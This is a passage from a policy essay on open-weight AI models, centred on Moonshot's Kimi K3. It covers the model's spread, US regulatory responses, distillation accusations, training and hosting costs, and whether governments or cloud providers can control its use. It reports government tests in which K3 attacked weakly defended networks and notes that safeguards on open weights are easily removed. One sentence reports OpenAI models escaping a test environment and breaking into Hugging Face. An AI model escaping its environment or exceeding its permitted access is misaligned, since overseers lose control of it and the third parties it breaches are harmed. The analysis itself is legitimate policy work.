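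Customers wanted K3 anyway. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. When the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output.

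### Downloads, copies and licences

Download counts for earlier open-weight models indicate how widely such files spread. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* listing on Hugging Face showed 5.35 million downloads in spring 2026. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, said in September 2025 that its Qwen models had passed 600 million downloads and that developers had made more than 170,000 modified versions.

Download counts are higher than the number of people with a copy, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. But even if only one Kimi K2.5 download in a thousand came from a separate person who kept the file, over 5,000 people have it. That is five times as many holders as in the earlier example, where a government had almost no chance of eliminating every copy. The publisher's own page also soon stops being the only source. Another Hugging Face user has posted a full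 set of K3's weight files, along with the text of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description.

Under the main condition of K3's licence, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million over twelve months. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, only required very large products to display the model's name.

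These terms protect Moonshot's income and give it some power over big hosting companies, which it can find and sue, but not over a criminal who runs K3 on a rented server. A licence that banned hacking would do little better, because Moonshot would have to find out who had broken it and then sue in a court that could enforce the judgment. Someone already breaking hacking laws is also unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

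### Washington's response

US officials had been looking for ways to limit Chinese models for about a year before K3. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Axios, describes several plans. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have restricted their access to American technology. It also circulated a draft rule based on its powers over supply-chain security. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for incidents.

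None of these plans took effect, because some officials feared that they would hold back innovation. In June 2026 a panel from several departments approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

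The discussion resumed within days of K3's release. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against any Chinese developer found to have stolen American technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

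Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information suggesting that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Fable 5, and also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand (The Express Tribune, 2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models in this way.

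Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as backing open-weight models while threatening Chinese companies over how they had made theirs. That position does little about the problem that one developer's release can undo control over the others, since a model trained entirely by honest means would be just as hard to recall.

The measures that followed were narrower than a ban. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, an order from late July removed DeepSeek from federal agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security made the order public on 19 October. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), called the action discriminatory and said it applied to Chinese companies' AI products in civilian agencies. A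 US Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad took effect on 19 November.

None of this removes K3 from a computer that already has it. A week before the weights came out, Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that downloads could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would probably still work on large American companies, which have much to lose by breaking the law. Amodei objects that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His company sells closed models and would gain from a ban, so his opposition to one carries some weight. But he wants mandatory safety tests, and according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks say that scrutiny of open models can entrench the largest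 companies.

### Whether somebody will always publish

Moonshot had a practical reason to release K3's weights. It couldn't serve all the customers it had attracted, and Krywko explains that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. A developer short of chips can reach far more users this way than through its own service, so American limits on chips may even strengthen the incentive to release weights.

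But few developers publish models near the top of the field. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. The calculation with ten developers assumed that each decides independently, but the four companies behind these models answer to one government. If that government came to see publication as a danger to itself, it could stop all four. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too. Whether somebody will always publish therefore depends partly on Chinese policy. Developers in other countries also publish, and they would have to stop too.

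Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta published the weights of the next version that July.

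A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's customers put an older model from the French developer online. Meta and Mistral had already given the leaked weights to outsiders. Nobody has shown that a thief can as easily take a leading closed model from its developer's own servers, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by the end of 2025. But a successful theft would matter more than the LLaMA leak did, because it could put one of the strongest models into circulation, whereas developers have mostly published the weights of models somewhat behind the best.

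### Whether a published model is dangerous enough

K3 is good enough for cyberattacks on easy targets. In one of ten runs, it completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, which cost between $300 and $1,500 at K3's usual price, depending on how many are output. At one success in ten runs, a completed attack would cost roughly $3,000 to $15,000, though one success is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

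The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. K3 failed every time at the harder job of turning flaws in a modern browser into full control of a machine. A government worried about criminals extorting money from a small clinic should take K3 seriously, but at least in July, the American closed models were a greater threat to well-defended banks.

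Those closed models come with safeguards and monitoring. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and stricter ones might not have helped for long. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking before K3, CAISI notes that people can get around any open-weight model's safeguards by running it themselves. An attacker may find a weaker model that never refuses more useful than a stronger one whose developer monitors its use and could report him.

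The evidence on biology is more worrying in one respect. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of risky laboratory work. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that the best models on the test, some of them open-weight, came within five points of estimated human expert performance. But someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice, and the test didn't measure whether the model would get them past those obstacles.

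Publishing a model makes little difference to some dangers. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so neither a ban on publishing nor a public release elsewhere would determine whether this happens.

The argument is strongest for abilities that a published model already has. After K3, restricting a closed model that can do no more than K3 will not keep those abilities from a determined attacker. But K3 did not match the closed models' skill at exploiting browser flaws, so restricting those models could still limit access to that skill. Whether control over more advanced abilities lasts depends on who reaches them next and whether they publish their model.

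### What a delay is worth

A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could make CFCs only by building and running plants. If a country with a tenth of world production had refused to join and every other country had stopped, nine tenths of production would have ended. The holdout could have expanded, but it would have needed more factories, more raw materials and buyers willing to evade the trade ban. Even illegal CFC-11 production in the 2010s raised yearly emissions by an amount equal to less than 2 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies reported making in 1987.

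Moonshot doesn't need to run anything to keep K3 available. Its one release could supply every country, including those with strict rules for their own developers, and a copy costs almost nothing to make. If Moonshot regretted the release, it could withhold its next model but couldn't recall K3, whereas a country that stayed outside the Protocol could have joined later and closed its plants.

That makes a holdout far more serious for AI than for CFCs, but delay still has value. In the example with ten developers, binding nine of them raises the average wait for a release from just over one year to five years. The gain depends heavily on which developer remains unbound. If the tenth publishes models as part of its business, as Moonshot does, the wait hardly changes.

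A delay also helps more with some dangers than with others. A few extra months could let software companies fix flaws before attackers have a tool for finding them. They would help much less against a new virus, where Amodei expects the defence to take several years even in the best case.

Governments may be able to lengthen the time between major releases without recalling models already released. The Business Times reported in late November that Moonshot, which usually takes six months between major releases, expected to take a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Over three years, it would make about three major releases instead of six. Z.ai had already fallen behind with GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had got better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, and the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. These accounts come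 from unnamed people, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Z.ai also partly got round the problem on 23 November by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models roughly three to four times its size.

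## The view that control still rests with the few who can train the next model

Anyone who can rent a large server can now run Kimi K3, and no government can undo that. But training the next model takes thousands of chips, a huge amount of prepared text and engineers who have done it before. This leads to a more hopeful view of developer concentration: releasing one model does not determine who will have the abilities of the next, so governments can still exert control through the organisations able to train it.

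K3 failed against modern browsers, for instance, so at least one dangerous skill is still worth keeping private. The line between old and new abilities is a little blurred, since users can get more out of an old model by fine-tuning it or writing better software around it. The larger uncertainties are how many organisations can train a more capable model and whether they will all keep it private.

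### Who can train a leading model

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight models. Of the main publishers, 13 are based in China, nine in the United States and two in Europe. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, account for about three quarters of downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly half the total.

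Popularity is a poor guide to who could train a dangerous model, so the table below lists publishers of larger or more capable models. Hedlin names the leading Chinese models, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a South Korean model, names several mid-sized rivals. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones.

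| Organisation | Country | Recent open-weight model | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AI models |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion weights) | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | AI models, with a hedge fund behind it |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | AI models |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5 (310 billion) | Phones, cars |
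| Amazon | US | Ergo | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| Meta | US | Muse Glimmer | Advertising |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Super | Chips |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Closed AI models |
| Mistral | France | Medium 3.5 (128 billion) | AI models |
| Cohere | Canada | Command A+ (218 billion) | AI models for businesses |
| Upstage | South Korea | Solar Open 2 | AI models for businesses |

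The list omits some developers, such as Google, which publishes its small Gemma models, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up that launched an open-weight model in July. But perhaps only five of the twelve on it (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon) have a good case for being near the front. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, counted four substantial providers of closed models in its review of 2025. Adding them gives about nine organisations, though another observer might easily count seven or twelve.

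Developers disclose a model's size more often than its training cost, and the costs they disclose cover only part of the work. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, its 2024 model, at $5.6 million in rented chip time, which excludes earlier research and experiments. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

The usual formula for training computation gives a rough idea for K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token. Suppose Moonshot trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1:

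6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a quarter of the computation used to train Llama 3.1, an older and much weaker model. If each of Nvidia's B300 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run takes about 2.7 million chip-hours. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $19 million.

Moonshot may well have used more text, and the estimate leaves out later rounds of training, failed experiments and salaries. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is probably a better guide to a newcomer's total spending. Still, many companies and most governments could find $19 million. They are more likely to lack thousands of modern chips in one place and staff who know which experiments are worth running.

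Some of that knowledge is now public. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Their developers also released 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code for each step and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Another team can use the same method or resume the training from a checkpoint.

Governments are also funding more developers to train models. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, at least 21 of which involve training from scratch. Most are national-language models far from the frontier, but Japan, India, Germany and South Korea have projects that aim to reach it. The group that can train a leading model is small today but could grow.

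### Whether distillation lets others skip the work

Distillation is the main objection to the claim that few can train the next model. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model and saves the replies. It discards bad replies, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. If the stronger model was using software tools or working through a long problem, the weaker one learns some of those methods too.

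Distillation is itself a legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

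The White House then accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own models on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Moonshot's best-known answer came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside researchers who complained that officials had offered no evidence and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted.

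Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release, on 9 June. Customers had it for about three days before the US government ordered it offline, and for another two weeks between its return and K3's launch. Moonshot would have had 18 or 19 days to collect answers. Nobody could train a model like K3 from scratch in that time, but fine-tuning an almost finished one is much quicker.

Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with earlier models to Moonshot. If Moonshot had collected the same number with Fable 5, at 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the text in the training estimate above. At the same chip speed, one training pass through them would take about 3,000 chip-hours, or three hours on 1,000 chips. Collecting the exchanges would take longer, at around 180,000 a day.

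So the joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks K3 is just a copy of Fable 5. But it is a weak reply to US officials, who accused Moonshot of distilling several American models, including Fable 5, because the older ones had been available for months.

The same figures show that distillation saves very little computation, since Moonshot would still have had to do the other 99.9 per cent of the training. It would save on research instead, because a good set of worked answers can replace a lot of expensive experts and trial and error. Nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's skill came from such answers.

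The indirect evidence is mixed. MiniMax allegedly collected more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet Hedlin puts DeepSeek, not MiniMax, among the leaders, so the quantity of copied answers isn't decisive. But The Business Times' unnamed sources partly blamed Z.ai's recent delays on American developers' success in blocking distillation. K3's uneven abilities are also consistent with some copying. It nearly matched Fable 5 at programming, where Fable answers freely, but was far behind the American models at hacking, where Fable's safeguards block much of what a copier would want. Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking.

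Distillation probably helps a capable developer catch up faster, but does much less for one that can't train a large model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading closed developer makes an advance, other developers work out how it was done, and the gap closes. Distillation is one of several methods they use. By the paper's measure, the time open-weight models take to catch up has roughly halved with each new period.

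A rival also needs access to a model to copy it. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before Fable's release. For most of that time, a rival with fake customer accounts couldn't have queried the new model. A leading developer can therefore delay its followers by delaying its own launch, though it loses sales. Blocking them is harder once the model is on sale, and Uren doubts that the United States can do it. Hedlin would rather closed developers sold distillation rights to American publishers of open-weight models, which would at least let the sellers choose who learns from their models.

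### Why developers publish

Companies that give away expensive models usually expect something in return. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several benefits for Chinese developers. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention when it released a reasoning model in January 2025, and other start-ups saw that such attention could help them attract investors and staff. Companies that build on Qwen may go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services. Releasing weights also lets developers that are short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, keep more of them for training.

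Publishing models also puts pressure on American prices. Any hosting company can offer a published model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it, and the closed developers then have to justify charging more. Webster thinks this may appeal to officials in Beijing who resent American chip controls.

Nvidia and national governments have different motives. Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run models, whoever trained them. Governments that pay for a national model often want local companies to build on it. Chavez finds that 43 of the 50 national projects have released their weights or say they will.

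Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. According to Hedlin, some publishers have struggled to raise money because investors can't see how free weights will pay. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to improve their models continuously from users' reactions. A publisher whose users run the model elsewhere gets much less of that feedback. The article predicts that the future of open models will depend more on economics than on technical ability, which seems right. If so, a government could prevent some open releases without a ban by making closed models more profitable.

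### Meta and Alibaba change course

Meta was the main American publisher of open models for years. Its Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, and Chavez finds that Llama was the base model in 14 of the 36 cases where a national project named the model it had built on. But Lambert and Brand find that Meta's share of usage among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later.

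In 2026 Meta kept its new Muse Spark model closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said it "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's threshold for high risk. By September Meta had published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal device.

Meta, which used to publish its models' weights, tested a model, found a danger and withheld the weights. It is hard to know how much the danger influenced the decision. Meta had been losing users to Chinese publishers, so it gave up less by closing its best model than it would have two years earlier.

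Alibaba's case is more recent and less clear. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max as a service only. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast makes the change sound bigger than it is, because Alibaba had opened the top of its range only once before. Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first Max model with published weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. Alibaba still plans to publish the small and medium Qwen4 models one after another, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

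The launch announcement did not mention publishing the Max weights, so Alibaba could still do it later. Alibaba has an obvious financial motive to withhold them, since other companies can sell access to a published Qwen model without sending customers to Alibaba's cloud. The government may also have influenced the decision. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly barring public release. Beijing has also drafted export rules that could affect open weights.

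Danger seems a less likely reason for keeping the weights private. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which would also have made the weights safer to publish. Keeping them private also doesn't hold back much ability. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on a test of command-line work, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

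### Ten developers or two governments

Suppose ten developers each have a model too dangerous to publish, and each independently withholds it with a probability of 0.9. The chance that nobody publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the same ten answer to two governments, each with a 0.9 probability of stopping every release in its country, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent. To match that on their own, the developers would each have to withhold their model with a probability of about 0.98.

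The difference grows if the same decision recurs with each generation of models. The table below covers the governments of the five countries with a publisher listed earlier.

| Who decides, each with a 0.9 chance of preventing release | No release of one generation | No release of three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | 35% | 4% |
| Five governments | 59% | 21% |
| Two governments | 81% | 53% |
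| One joint decision by all governments | 90% | 73% |

This is the best argument for treating concentration as useful even after K3. The Montreal Protocol had a similar structure, since it bound governments and left them to limit their own producers. The argument also shows that moderately reliable control becomes less likely to hold with each generation, since even the joint decision fails more than a quarter of the time over three generations.

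All of this depends on governments being as careful as companies. If each of the two governments had only a 59 per cent chance of stopping releases, they would do no better than the ten developers. A government's mistake can also have wider effects, because one decision to allow publication frees every developer in the country to publish.

Companies may withhold a dangerous model even if their government fails to stop its release. Suppose each country has five of the developers, and each developer withholds its model with a probability of 0.9 if its government fails to act. The chance of no release from one country is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 96 per cent, and the chance of no release from either country is about 92 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because a government that allows the release of dangerous models may well have told its companies to publish them.

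Developers' decisions are probably not independent either. Ten companies that see the same alarming test result are likely to react in similar ways, so the chance that all of them withhold their models is probably higher than 35 per cent. If the test misses the danger, they may all publish. Competition makes withholding less likely, because a company that expects a rival to publish next month gains little by waiting.

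The calculations also leave out theft and assume all ten developers reach the dangerous level together. In practice, one or two would get there first, so fewer decisions would have to be right until the others caught up.

The 0.9 for each government is the weakest number. Webster thinks China could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that the government did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster takes this to mean that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If China's chance of stopping a dangerous release were 0.5 and the United States' were 0.9, the chance of no release would be only 0.45.

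Much therefore depends on what would change the Chinese government's mind. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would, because running the best models takes expensive hardware and the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on China's own interests are more likely to change it, though K3's hacking ability evidently was not enough.

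## The view that control passes to those who host and run the models

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips. Many people who use Kimi K3 never download the weights. They send requests to a company that runs the model for them, often on servers it rents from a cloud provider. So even if Beijing keeps letting its developers publish weights, governments may still be able to act on the businesses between the publisher and the user: the sites that distribute weights, the companies that serve open models, the clouds that rent out servers, and anyone who owns a lot of chips.

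*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, but it too looks to the companies between developers and customers, because they can see how customers use a model. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own digital systems. The answers depend largely on how much hardware a model needs.

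### What it takes to run one copy

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits each one uses:

bytes of memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size a few years ago. Real files are usually a bit bigger, partly because they keep some numbers at higher precision. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the description of a trimmed version of Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2.6, lists the full model at about 555 gigabytes. Seven chips would leave about 5 gigabytes for the working memory the model needs for the text it is processing. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, gives the requirement as eight.

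Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, is K3 with much more late-stage training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it still has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. K3's actual files are slightly larger, at 1,560 gigabytes, and would need twenty 80-gigabyte chips. AMD estimates that on eight of the newest chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, K3's weights fill about 66 per cent of the memory and a million tokens of working text another 5 per cent.

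| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory by the formula | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 3.8 billion | 4 | 1.9 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Devstral Small (Mistral) | 24 billion | 4 | 12 GB | One 32 GB graphics card, or a well-equipped laptop |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Eight 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 | 875 GB | Eight 141 GB chips |
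| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | Eight 288 GB chips |

QuantTrio's compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most of K3's weights at 2.5 bits each so that the model fits on a single server of an older type. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat worse. Even at this size, K3 cannot run on a home computer.

### One copy and thousands

One copy of a model in a server's memory can do many jobs at once. By AMD's figures, the memory left after loading K3's weights can hold nearly seven million tokens of working text. If each agent (a model working through a task by itself, with software tools) uses 100,000 tokens of that, about 67 fit. AMD leaves out some overheads, so fifty is a reasonable round number. The chips should also be fast enough for fifty agents, which need 2,500 tokens a second if each writes 50. Eight chips could in theory produce about 38,000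 tokens a second, assuming 2 operations per active weight per token and 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second.

At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, the costs are:

| Agents running at once | Servers | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 1 | 8 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 160 | $28,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,600 | $276,000 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 160,000 | $28 million |

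Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot's advice to run K3 on 64 or more chips. That advice suits a company with many customers, but someone who wants K3 for one purpose can ignore it.

A single server is enough for harms that depend on one good answer or one break-in, such as getting past a difficult step in making a weapon or extorting money from a clinic. Some fraud needs even less, because a model on a laptop can write convincing messages all day. Thousands of agents are useful for attacking many organisations at once, reading a whole population's messages, or running a large research programme.

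The boundary isn't firm, because an attacker with less hardware can run it for longer. One server running for twenty days does as much work as twenty servers running for one day. The attacker needs all twenty only if speed matters, for instance because software companies are about to fix the flaw he is exploiting.

### Download sites

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the biggest site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A government could order a site like this to remove a dangerous model or to check who is downloading it. Such an order could contain a small leak, but after a popular release it would mainly deter casual users. K3's description on Hugging Face links to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, which an American order would not reach.

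American law makes such an order difficult. Stout notes that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. A ban on the model file itself under the president's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) also doubts that a true download ban would be lawful.

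Free speech is another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still class a restriction on releasing an open model as a prior restraint. A prior restraint is censorship before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

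A lighter duty on download sites might be more useful. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for what it controls. He would therefore make a download site responsible for the information it shows about a model's origin and the security checks it runs on files. This would help honest users avoid tampered copies, but it would not stop a criminal who wants the genuine file.

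### Companies that serve open models

A company that runs K3 for paying customers has most of the powers that Anthropic had over Fable 5. Stout calls such companies the likely "least-cost avoiders", a legal term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. In September, Sharma said the White House was still considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

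The effect would depend on what the companies were liable for. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year from serving K3 and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit over a customer's crime. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, so it should drop the model. If the law protects companies that make reasonable checks, and this cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000 plus the cost of the checks, and serving K3 may still be profitable. Liability without this protection would work like a ban for all but the companies most willing to take risks, while the protection would give companies a reason to watch for abuse.

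Anyone refused by a serving company can rent a bare server and run the model there. The software for this is free, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for K3 on the day the weights came out. Setup takes some skill, so monitoring by serving companies would probably stop impulsive or incompetent misusers but not professional ones.

Liability for serving companies could also make it harder for people to defend themselves against cyberattacks. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a case from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face needed to show real attack commands to an AI model, but the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work. It instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events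 in hours. If liability pushed serving companies to adopt the same filters, a victim without suitable hardware might have no model to use for this work.

Sanctions on the developer could affect these companies indirectly. If the US Treasury forbade Americans from dealing with Moonshot, large American hosts could probably no longer sign the agreement K3's licence requires. They would then have to stop serving K3 or breach the licence. Hosts below the licence's revenue threshold need no agreement, so they might be able to continue. The first to leave the market would be the biggest and most visible companies, which are the easiest to regulate.

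### Identity checks at the clouds

Cloud providers rent out the bare servers, so they can see customers who avoid the serving companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting as an easy way for foreign organisations barred from buying advanced chips to get computing power. It discusses a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to some foreign use of American servers, which would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities more carefully.

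A cloud provider usually knows who is paying, how many chips they have rented and for how long, but it often can't see what they are running. Renting 1,600 chips is unusual enough to justify questions, but renting eight is routine, and a customer using K3 to review contracts looks much like one using it to plan a burglary.

Suppose 100,000 customers rent eight-chip servers and ten of them are criminals. A screening system that flags 90 per cent of criminals and only 1 per cent of honest customers would flag nine criminals and about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Investigators could still find the list useful, but a rule that cut off everyone on it would be hard to defend. Setting the threshold at 1,000 chips would make the list far shorter, but it would miss every crime committed with a single server.

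Criminals can get round identity checks with front companies, stolen accounts or a cloud provider in another country. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its own service, which suggests that a basic sign-up process stops little. The checks burden small firms and foreigners most, because they have more trouble proving who they are than a bank does. According to a Just Security essay on software export bans, applying export controls to open models would force developers to check identities too, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

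Cloud providers are still better placed than download sites to stop a very large operation, because a customer of that size can't easily hide or move. In November TechNode carried a report that American pressure had led Oracle to cancel a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Governments have no comparable way to stop someone who has already downloaded a model.

### Bans on using a model

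A government can also forbid people to use a model, wherever they got it. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing. For instance, the annual defence law passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. These rules protect government data and are easy to enforce because the government is the customer, but they don't affect which models criminals run.

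Even large companies with lawyers and auditors might struggle to comply with a general ban. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. An engineer can also fine-tune and rename a banned model, and a customer who buys the resulting product may not know which model it uses.

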